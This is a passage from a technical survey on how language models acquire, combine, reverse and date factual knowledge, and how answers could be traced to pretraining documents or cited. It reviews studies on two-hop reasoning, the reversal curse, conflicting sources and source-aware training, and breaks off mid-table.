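If a model still gives the right answer after researchers have removed every document that states the fact, it may have worked the answer out from other text. Suppose no document in a corpus says which country Marie Curie was born in, but a model answers "Poland". It could have got there in at least four ways:

- One document makes a more specific statement, such as that she was born in Warsaw. ("Obama was born in Honolulu" implies in the same way that he was born in Hawaii.)
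- Two documents form a chain. One says that Curie was born on Freta Street, and the other says that Freta Street is in Poland.
- Many documents form a pattern. Each gives the distance from her birthplace to a different city, and together they fix the location.
- The model guesses, either from her Polish maiden name, Skłodowska, or because "Poland" is a common answer to such questions.

The first two differ only in degree. The Honolulu example also needs a second fact, that Honolulu is in Hawaii, but that fact appears in so many documents that a model has almost certainly learned it. Freta Street appears on far fewer pages, so the chain may depend on one particular document.

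### A test to tell the routes apart

To tell these routes apart, one could edit the evidence so that it points to a different answer, retrain the model, and ask again. For example, if Lyon replaces Warsaw in the documents about Curie and the answer changes to "France", the model was using her birthplace. Editing the evidence is better than deleting it, because the model may still guess correctly without it.

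The table shows whether the answer should change after each edit, assuming that the model uses only one route and that each piece of evidence about Curie occurs once.

| Route | Edit all the evidence about Curie | Edit one document about Curie | Edit one document that supplies the link | Give Curie an Italian name throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More specific statement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
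| Chain of two documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pattern | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guess from her name | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guess of a common answer | No | No | No | No |

Real cases would be less clear-cut, since a model may combine a weak guess with some evidence. Every column also requires another training run, which takes too much compute for a large corpus. Most researchers have instead fine-tuned models on invented facts, where the names give no clue to the answer and the researchers control the documents.

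### Chains across two documents

A two-hop question requires two facts in sequence, connected by a bridge entity. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to link the song to Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, and then link him to his mother, Lula. In these studies the model has to answer immediately. If it could write out the intermediate step (known as chain of thought), it would only need to recall two facts that documents do state.

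Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both steps inside LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using 45,595 prompts. For the first step, they compared prompts that mentioned "Superstition" with prompts that mentioned another singer's song, such as "Thriller". In about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, the model's hidden state at the end of the description pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder when the song was his.

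To test the second step, they strengthened this internal recall of the singer and checked whether the model's answers moved closer to those it gave for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The answers moved closer in 60% of cases. Both steps worked in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But if the two steps were independent, the first step's 70% and the second's 60% would give 42%, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones.

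The averages combine types of question with very different results. For up to 23% of the 52 types, Yang and colleagues found both steps in more than 80% of the prompts. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

These measurements are of hidden states, so they don't show how often the models answered correctly. They also can't rule out that a model learned the association from a single document. A web page about "Superstition" might mention Stevie Wonder's mother, and a model could learn to associate the song with her name without using the bridge. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites later evidence that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of models' success on real two-hop questions. Pretraining corpora are so large that it is hard to filter out every document that mentions both ends of a chain.

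Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the facts. In one of their chains, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such chains, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243, for which the training data included only the separate facts.

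| How the model got the two facts | Two-hop accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above zero |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above zero |
| First invented, second learned in pretraining | About 20% |

The first row shows the result that became known as the "two-hop curse". The models had learned both facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps, but otherwise they did no better than chance.

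One possible reason is that a model runs its layers in a fixed order, so it has to look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If that were the only obstacle, and the model stored facts in random layers, the order would be right about half the time and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues tried training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into the layers above, but this didn't help either.

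In the same-document case, "Russ" and "Showing" appear together, so the model can learn to predict the city directly from the name, and a correct answer doesn't show that it followed the chain. A study of chains in a real corpus would therefore have to exclude questions for which any document mentions both ends of the chain, even if no document states the answer.

The last row gives the best evidence that models can combine facts from separate documents. The researchers taught Llama 3 invented facts about people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a fact from pretraining, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language. No existing document could link an invented person to Scala's creator. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the pretraining facts, so it would have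 scored around 65% if it had always combined the facts it could recall. It scored 20%, about a third of that.

This also closely parallels the Honolulu case, since it combines a newly learned specific fact with a widely known one. It suggests that a model can't be relied on to know every consequence of a statement it has learned, even when the other fact needed is widely known.

### Why some chains work

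A model can combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this puzzling difference, based on a small transformer that they trained from scratch on symbolic facts. They trained it on every individual fact but used only some of these facts to build two-hop training examples.

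The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop examples, whether or not the first fact had. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training lasted.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the work is split between the layers. When the model processes a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they had never learned to do for facts that appeared only on their own in training. When the researchers shared weights between the lower and upper layers and ran the model's output through them a second time, the model could answer all the types of question.

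This fits the results for Llama 3 and GPT-4o. In the failed tests, the second fact had never been part of a two-hop training example. In the successful tests, the second fact was real, and pretraining text had probably used it indirectly in many ways. If so, a model's answer about Nadia may depend partly on sentences about the creator of someone else's favourite language. But this extrapolates from an eight-layer model, and nobody has traced an answer to such sentences.

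Newer models do better on real facts, though progress hasn't been steady. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few documents are likely to connect Tesla with radon, which makes a memorised answer less likely but doesn't rule one out. Without writing out any steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and did better than the later Opus 4.5.

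Models can have difficulty combining facts even when the prompt states them. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) tested pretrained models on a prompt that gives three people's birth years, states three times that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and then asks when one of these other people was born. The best models, transformers with 8 billion weights pretrained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They lost most of this advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

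Training specifically for the task can help. With the method in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), models answered two-hop questions about as well as they did with chain of thought. When the fine-tuning data contained the necessary facts, accuracy was over 20% higher than with other methods that don't write out the steps. As these methods spread, more answers may depend on pairs of documents that never mention each other's subjects.

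### Inference from scattered evidence

The clearest example of a model learning from a pattern is an experiment by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between these and other cities. One training example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km.

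One distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one. A second distance leaves two points where the circles cross, and a third usually settles which one is right. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 km, so the model needed more evidence than this. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't just name a nearby city.

When asked which city a code stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. Given five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, they assigned an average probability of 57% to the one commonly eaten in the hidden city, compared with 20% for guessing.

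Treutlein and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by measuring how often the models gave each city's name regardless of the code in the question. A model that often answered "Paris" regardless of the code would do no better than this baseline, but the fine-tuned models consistently beat it. A model without fine-tuning did no better than its baseline when given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt. This result makes it more likely that the models inferred the cities during fine-tuning than that they recalled individual distances and combined them when answering.

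The conditions were favourable, however. Each city had 5,045 training examples, and the researchers told the model that the codes stood for real cities. They also chose famous cities because the method often failed on less famous ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5's bias towards common answers led it to answer "Istanbul", even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities.

In another of the paper's tasks, each document recorded a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% reliability. The researchers could tell which of these coins a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model had trained on for 22 of the 24 models, using the probabilities the models gave in their answers. But the models' accuracy was low overall, and they failed a test of whether a coin was biased at all.

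GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They obtained similar results with Llama 3, but only on a logic task, so the evidence for the city result comes from two OpenAI models. An ordinary pretraining corpus would rarely contain thousands of consistent clues about one unnamed thing, and the clues would be mixed with much irrelevant text. But the greater variety of such a corpus might make these inferences easier, as Treutlein and colleagues point out.

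### When a document states the fact but the model can't recall it

A model can also fail to recall a fact that its training documents do state. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test, which used invented celebrities with randomly paired names and descriptions. The name always came first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first for others. A model that had learned the fact about Barrington with her name first couldn't reliably name her when given only the description.

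This matters for tracing because a model may fail to complete a fact even when a document states it. The city guide in the toy corpus reads "Warsaw is the birthplace of Marie Curie". A model that predicts text from left to right learns from this sentence to produce her name after the city, but it isn't trained to produce "Warsaw" after her name. If the city guide were the only document about her birthplace, the model might fail to complete "Marie Curie was born in". *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes part of the problem to the training objective.

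According to Balesni and colleagues, the curse occurs in models pretrained on natural text as well as those fine-tuned on invented facts. Grosse and colleagues observed it in a 2023 study of influence functions. A document that states a fact can therefore have little influence on the answer to a question that asks for the fact in the other direction. A gradient method that ranked the city guide low for the Curie query could be right about its influence, but a benchmark that labels supporting documents would count the low ranking as a mistake.

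In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items in a corpus to be very common and most to be rare, because a rare fact is more likely to appear in only one order.

Their remedy is to train on every text twice, once as written and once with the words reversed. Names stay intact, so the city guide would become "Marie Curie of birthplace the is Warsaw", and the model would have to predict "Warsaw" after her name. Reverse training gave far better results on reversed questions than ordinary training with the same total computation. It also improved results on standard tests when both methods used the same data, though it then required more computation.

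Models can sometimes reverse what they have learned without this help. In *Connecting the Dots*, models trained to compute the output of a hidden function, such as $x + 14$, could also compute the input from the output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse didn't apply because the functions followed simple rules, unlike the arbitrary pairing of a name with a film, and because the models had already learned how to invert a function during pretraining.

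### What counts as the source

TrackStar's results include a useful document that the entailment model marked as wrong. When Chang and colleagues traced the answer "Dutch" for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top-ranked passage was a short genealogy that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam and says that his ancestors were from the Netherlands.

Chang and colleagues call the example multi-hop reasoning, because the model could get from Amsterdam to the Netherlands and from there to Dutch. If it did, its answer came from both the genealogy and whatever taught it that people in the Netherlands speak Dutch.

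The ranking alone doesn't show that the model reasoned this way. It may have guessed from his surname, which also looks Dutch, as TrackStar's results suggested for Alemayehu Shumye. One could test this by retraining the model with the passage edited to replace Amsterdam with Lyon and Dutch ancestors with French ones. If the model then answered "French", that would show it had used the passage, while "Dutch" would suggest it had relied on the name or on other documents about him.

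If two documents form a chain, it makes little sense to ask which of them is the source. With $v$ again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the interaction between documents $A$ and $B$ is

$$J(A,B) = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

where every model also trains on the rest of the corpus.

| Case | Neither document | Only A | Only B | Both | Effect of removing either one | Interaction |
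|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both state the fact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| They form a chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model guesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the separate effects gives a total of 2 for the chain, although the two documents together account for only one correct answer. The total is 0 for two statements of the same fact. Splitting the credit equally would give each document one half in both cases, but would hide whether the model needed both documents or just one. A ranked list has the same limitation because it gives each document its own score.

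Facts that a model infers from a pattern across many examples are even harder to trace. Removing one or two of the 5,045 distance examples about City 50337 would almost certainly change nothing. A word search could find these examples by the code name, but it would have no basis for ranking one above another, and none of them contains the word "Paris". The model's information about where the real Paris is comes from pretraining documents, which don't contain the code name.

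Removal experiments that search for documents naming both the subject and the object can also leave a whole chain in the corpus, because each document in the chain may name only one of them.

A benchmark could handle chains by labelling sets of documents instead of single ones. A method would succeed on a question only if its top results included at least one complete set, either a single document that states the fact or the documents containing both halves of a chain. Invented chains would supply reliable labels, but the model would have to be able to combine the facts. The model of Zhang and colleagues can do this with facts it had practised combining, and it is small enough to retrain without either half of a chain.

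## What does a model recall when documents conflict or are outdated?

A corpus can support several answers to the same question. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a study in which Google searches for 25% of unambiguous factual questions returned conflicting evidence. There are at least four kinds of disagreement:

| Kind | Example | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | Some pages name Andy Jassy as head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Others name Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. | When each statement was true |
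| Error | One page says that Marie Curie was born in Paris. | Which page is wrong |
| Disputed claim | Some writers place Homer's birth in Smyrna, others on Chios. | Who makes each claim, and why |
| Shared name | George Washington was a president, or a jazz trombonist born in 1907. | Which person the text is about |

The first and last kinds aren't real contradictions. Pages about Jassy may have been true when they were written, and both statements about George Washington are still true. But training treats all four kinds the same way. Different words follow similar text, and training adjusts the model's weights to fit each of them.

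### Why the commoner answer wins

Suppose 90 passages name Jassy as the head of AWS and 30 name Garman, and nothing before the name shows which one will follow. (This leaves out Adam Selipsky, who ran AWS between them.) If the model gives Jassy a probability of $p$ and Garman $1-p$, the average cross-entropy loss on the name is

$$L(p) = -0.75\log p - 0.25\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

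$$\frac{0.75}{p} = \frac{0.25}{1-p}, \qquad p = 0.75$$

The loss at this point is 0.56. It would be 0.69 if the model gave each name a probability of 0.5, and 1.16 if it gave Jassy 0.99, because the loss on the 30 passages about Garman would then be very high. With more than two answers, the loss is still lowest when each answer's probability equals its share of the passages.

A model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would name Garman a quarter of the time, but one that always gave its most likely answer would not name him until the passages about him outnumbered those about Jassy. That could take years if old pages stay online.

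Errors often do less harm than outdated information because they differ from one another. If 40 passages give Curie's birthplace as Warsaw and 60 are split evenly among six wrong cities, Warsaw gets a probability of 0.4 and each wrong city gets 0.1, so the model still answers "Warsaw". Outdated pages mostly agree with one another, so the correct answer is less likely to be more probable than the outdated one.

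### How dates and sources can help

The calculation changes if the text before the name helps predict it. Suppose 80 of the passages begin with the date 2020 and all name Jassy. The other 40 begin with 2025, and 30 of them name Garman. The totals are still 90 for Jassy and 30 for Garman, but the best probability for Garman is now 0 after "2020" and 0.75 after "2025". The lowest possible average loss falls from 0.56 to 0.19, so training favours a model that uses the date. A source name or writing style can have the same effect if it helps predict the answer.

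A question with no date is still a problem. If the model in effect gives weight $w$ to reading it as a 2025 question and $1-w$ to reading it as a 2020 question, the probability that it answers Garman is $0.75w$. Garman is the most likely answer only if $w$ is above two-thirds.

Developers can also add dates deliberately. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes a method from 2022 that includes a timestamp in the training objective. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, instead trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question comes with a date, their system excludes every model whose training text runs past that date and combines the predictions of the rest. This reduced answers that were only correct after the question's date by up to 15%. Older models can still contribute outdated answers.

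### Effective knowledge cutoffs

Developers usually report one cutoff date for a model, based on when they gathered its training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured a separate effective cutoff for each resource, such as Wikipedia. This is the date of the version of the resource that the model fits best.

For Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity, which is lower for text the model predicts better, on the first 512 tokens of every version. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. The method doesn't need access to the training data, and it gave consistent results with as few as 100 articles.

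| Model | Wikipedia download in the training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | A few months before RedPajama's |
| FalconRW | None, only web pages up to February 2023 | Around January 2020 |

To explain the gaps, Cheng and colleagues searched the public training corpora for copies of the articles and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. In RedPajama, over 80% of the copies dated from before 2023, even though the corpus included the March 2023 download.

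One reason is that a web crawl collects whatever is online at the time, including old text. Crawls from 2023 contained versions of Wikipedia articles from as early as 2016. The other reason is that deduplication, which is supposed to remove repeated documents, missed some exact copies and many that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the dataset still contained copies of its articles from other sites.

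Removing duplicates can also make the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile, the corpus used for Pythia, deliberately includes its March 2020 Wikipedia download three times. In a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated text, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved back, because deduplication removed the extra copies of the newest version but left older web copies.

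An early effective cutoff makes outdated answers more likely but doesn't prove that the model gives them. Most of an article's wording stays the same when one fact in it changes, and perplexity averages over the whole article.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used verb tense to infer which year a model treats as the present. For 13 models that had only been pretrained, the estimates differed from the pretraining cutoff by 10 months on average. This is much smaller than RedPajama's gap of more than three years, but the two tests measure different things. A model might learn from a modest amount of recent text that 2022 is in the past, while most of what it has read about a particular job still names an earlier holder.

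### Steering a model towards a year

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables to generate 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored a model's answers by their word overlap with the correct answers for each year. LLaMA 2's training data runs to September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019.

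They then tried three ways of steering the 70-billion-weight model. The first added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the prompt, along with five example questions answered for that year. The second fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning a date. The third, adaptive fine-tuning, picked the latest year for which the model already seemed to know the answer to each question, and trained it to state that year before answering. They also tried the first two methods with 2021 instead of 2022.

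| Method | Score for 2021 answers | Score for 2022 answers | Score for the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt for 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| Prompt for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 2021 answers | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 2022 answers | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning on 2022 answers raised the score for that year by 62%, most likely because the model already had some of the newer answers and learned to treat undated questions as questions about 2022. In the AWS example, this would mean raising $w$. The model probably didn't learn the test answers from the fine-tuning data, because the two sets of questions came from different Wikipedia pages. Practice with the question format doesn't explain the gain either, since fine-tuning on answers from random years generally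 didn't move the model towards recent answers.

The scoring inflates the number of correct but outdated answers in the last column. The test questions have about 17 different answers each on average, and this column counts whichever year fits best, so even a guess has many chances to match.

LLaMA 2 was easiest to steer towards 2019. Fine-tuning it towards 2010 gave up to 2.8 times the original score for that year. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the most recent years are harder because the corpus contains too little text about them. People had almost three years to write about the events of 2019 before September 2022, but only months to write about those of 2022. The researchers couldn't check this explanation because LLaMA 2's training data isn't public.

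Later work has found the same problem and tried other remedies. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) gives the example of LLaMA 2 7B naming Yoshihide Suga as Japan's current prime minister, although he left office in 2021. The paper explores steering the model by changing its internal state while it answers, without fine-tuning. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that larger Qwen models gave more up-to-date answers than smaller ones, and suggests this is because the larger models trained on more data, including more recent information.

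### What happens when researchers train on conflicting facts

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how closely models match the frequencies in their training data by training them from scratch on maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov measured the share of probability the models assigned to the correct solution, out of all the solutions the error-generating program could have produced. A model that matched the frequencies exactly would assign it 50%.

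In a model with 86 million weights, the correct solution's share was 48.8% when the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, so the model showed no preference for the truth. The share was 59.0% when the errors were random. Changing the proportion of solutions that followed the false rule had a much larger effect. At 60%, the model preferred the false answer for 72% of problems, and at 80%, it did so for 90%.

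Comparing the correct solution with one random error, as earlier studies usually did, makes the model appear to prefer the truth 87% of the time. Much of this apparent preference arises because the model spreads its probability over many possible errors. Krestnikov withdrew some claims from an earlier version of the paper after correcting for this.

The models were small and trained on artificial text, although the main contrast also appeared in models with up to 3 billion weights. An outdated fact is more like the consistent rule than the random errors, so the results give little reason to expect a model to favour the current value when the old and current values appear equally often.

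In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether writing style affects which of two conflicting sets of facts a model favors. They invented 1,000 people and fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on ten biographies of each. Five gave one set of facts in one style, and the other five gave conflicting facts in another. The researchers then counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the first set.

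The model preferred facts from newspaper-style text over facts from novel-style text 63.9% of the time, and over facts from social media posts 60.7% of the time. It preferred correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time. It still preferred newspapers over novels when the test sentences were written like a novel, so a match in style with the test sentences doesn't explain the preference. The preference was 80.1% for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers.

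Li and colleagues think that models come to prefer a style or source if it usually agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they put an invented newspaper's name at the start of each biography. For some people, they added biographies that mostly agreed with one group of newspapers. The model then tended to prefer that group's facts about people with no added biographies. The preference grew as the added biographies became more one-sided. They also reversed the preference for newspaper style by making most of the added biographies agree with the novels.

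In another version, all the biographies came from the same newspaper, and only the issue number showed which group they belonged to. The model learned to prefer issues numbered below or above 1,000, depending on which had more support. A model could presumably learn to prefer recent dates in the same way, but agreement with the majority is a poor guide when a fact has just changed, because the newest documents then disagree with most of the corpus.

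Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's past reliability affects what a model learns from it later. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B in two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about each alias. Each definition started with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.
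2. The model trained on new definitions with the same two tags, but no questions or answers.

After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had the reliable tag. Since the tags were random strings and all the new definitions were true, the difference must have come from the first stage. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it grew when the tags were more consistently reliable or unreliable. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights.

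Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain one result that doesn't quite fit the others. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable tag. Their experiment never gave the model two competing definitions of the same new alias, so it shows that a source's reliability can affect learning, but not that reliability can outweigh frequency.

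In the experiment with newspaper names, the model's internal states separated the two groups when the name came before the facts, but not when it came after them. This makes sense for models that process text from left to right, because a source named at the end, as on many web pages, can't help predict the words before it.

In a study of invented facts, Chang, Park and colleagues found that the gains from a training passage fade as training continues. Passages seen later in training should therefore have an advantage over earlier ones. This wouldn't reliably favour newer facts, because developers usually shuffle the pretraining corpus, and a page from 2016 may come after one from 2023.

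Training on the newer value last doesn't guarantee that the model will recall it, either. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a model on false versions of real facts, such as Paris being the capital of Germany. Of the facts the model hadn't known beforehand, it gave the false answer for 55.6%, the true answer for 7.1%, and neither for 37.2%. Since the model supposedly didn't know these facts, the figures mostly show how unreliably it learned the new answers. Replacing a well-known fact could be harder.

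Models keep some record of the order in which they learned things. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages and found that its internal states for the entities from each stage lined up in the order of training. A model could use this record to favor what it learned last, but that would only help with outdated facts if it was trained on older documents before newer ones.

### Tracing the competing answers

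A trace of "Andy Jassy" alone might return ten pages that support the answer, all of them out of date. To explain why the model named him, one would need the supporting documents for each competing answer, with their dates and total counts. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Answer | Passages | Independent sources | Dates of the text | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
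| Andy Jassy | 90 | 25 | 2016–2021 | 0.75 |
| Matt Garman | 30 | 20 | 2024–2025 | 0.25 |

Passages and sources should be counted separately because copies affect training but add no evidence that a claim is true. Each passage should be dated by when its text was written, since the crawl may have happened years later. For Wikipedia, matching each copy to an old version of the article, as Cheng and colleagues did, gives a good estimate of that date.

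Comparing the counts with the model's probabilities helps to explain its answer. In the table they match, so frequency could explain the answer. If the model gave Jassy a probability of 0.95 instead, the reason might be passages that the search missed, or a source, style or date that favoured him.

The labels also have to account for time. "Jassy ran AWS until 2021" contains the old answer but doesn't conflict with the new one. An entailment model that only checked whether a passage links Jassy to running AWS would count that sentence as support for the outdated claim. Adding a time period to each fact triple would avoid this. For people who share a name, the first step would be to identify which person each passage is about, as LMEnt's entity labels do.

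Gradient methods could directly trace which documents favour each name. The query gradient would be the gradient of the difference between the two losses, $L(\text{Jassy}) - L(\text{Garman})$. Documents whose gradients have a positive dot product with it would favour Jassy over Garman, and those with a negative one would do the opposite. A page that only made the model expect an executive's name would raise both probabilities, so its effects on the two losses would largely cancel out. The counts would still be needed, because many weak influences can add up to a strong preference.

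None of the benchmarks from FTRACE-TREX to FakeWiki tests whether a method can return the evidence for each competing answer. DATE-LM comes close, because its training data includes both true and planted answers, but it only tests whether methods find the examples behind the planted one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) has a similar test with errors such as Korea in place of Canada. Its method found the fine-tuning examples responsible for the errors with nearly perfect precision, but the test didn't include finding the examples that support the correct answer.

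The dataset in *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) appears to be the closest match for the kinds of conflict this section covers. Annotators labelled disagreements among Google search results, with separate categories for outdated information and misinformation, and wrote the correct, current answer for cases in those two categories. Only 62 cases involve outdated information, and because the documents are search results, the labels don't show what a model trained on. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a similar set of categories.

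The training data in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) could be adapted for a tracing benchmark. The study continues pretraining a model on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom have two biographies that give different universities or employers. A second model trains on the same data with one biography from each conflicting pair removed. The study uses these models to look for conflicts inside the network. A tracing benchmark could add dates and vary the number of biographies supporting each answer, then test whether a method finds both sets of biographies and predicts how the model's answer changes when one set is removed.

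## Can a model be trained to cite its pretraining documents?

The tracing methods described so far look for sources after a model has answered. A developer could instead train the model to name a source with its answer. The developer attaches an identifier, such as a title or a code, to each document, and the model learns it along with the text. Further training teaches the model to follow each answer with the identifier of a document that supports it. With the toy corpus, the model would answer "Warsaw" and add "Biography". The model has to produce both the answer and the identifier from its weights, whereas a system that retrieves documents first can cite them from its prompt.

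### Identifiers in invented biographies

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. They generated 100,000 short documents, each containing roughly four facts about two to four invented people. Each fact appears in only one document. Each document's identifier combines the first three letters of each person's surname, so a document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston is "bro-goo-aus-joh".

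The experiment had three stages:

1. Continue pretraining the model on the documents with their identifiers. Each document appears in three versions, with its sentences in different orders.
2. Fine-tune the model on questions about half of the documents, with the identifier after each answer.
3. Test it on questions about the other half. The model gives its answer first and then an identifier, which has to be one that exists in the corpus.

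The model cited documents poorly in the test when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of each document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that an identifier at the end teaches the model to produce it after a whole document, whereas a question and answer contain only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. Keeping it at the end also worked much better when the model was trained to recite the rest of the document between its answer and the identifier, but this makes every answer longer.

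With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both right on about 42% of all the questions. With random eight-digit identifiers, it answered 95.9% correctly and cited the right document for 39.8% of those, so it got both right on about 38%.

The surname in a question is a weak clue to the identifier. There are 557 surnames and an average of three people per document, so each surname appears in roughly 540 documents. Picking one of these at random would be right about 0.2% of the time.

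Repeating the identifiers increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. The version that recites the document did less damage, but still more than training without identifiers. In all versions, training on artificial biographies caused some of the damage.

Shuffling the sentences within each document improved the citations. Copying facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations, so Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the model needs several versions of a document to link the document's facts to its identifier. However, copying a fact also gives it more than one source, so if the scoring accepted only the original document, some citations marked wrong may have named another document that stated the fact.

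### Passive and active indexing of real documents

Real documents are longer, and questions about them rarely repeat their wording. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark CitePretrainBench to test citation under these conditions. Its corpus has about 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, Common Crawl web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a collection of documents about fictional people and events. The identifiers are document titles, and a language model wrote new titles where the originals were missing or duplicated.

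Two of the four tasks require long answers with several citations, and an entailment model checks whether each cited document supports its claim. The other two require a single fact, and only the document used to write the question counts as correct. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct. For long answers, citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported; for single facts, it is the share of questions for which the model cites the correct document.

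The simplest training method, passive indexing, appends the title to each passage. Active indexing adds synthetic text that trains the link in two directions:

- **From source to fact:** A language model writes questions that name a document, such as "According to the biography, where was Marie Curie born?", and answers them from its text.
- **From fact to source:** A program groups related passages from two to four documents. A language model then writes a question that requires more than one of them, and an answer with a title after each claim.

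After this stage, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small set of questions with cited answers. They restricted citations to titles in the corpus. The table shows citation precision, in percent, for Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Training before the fine-tuning | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
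| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
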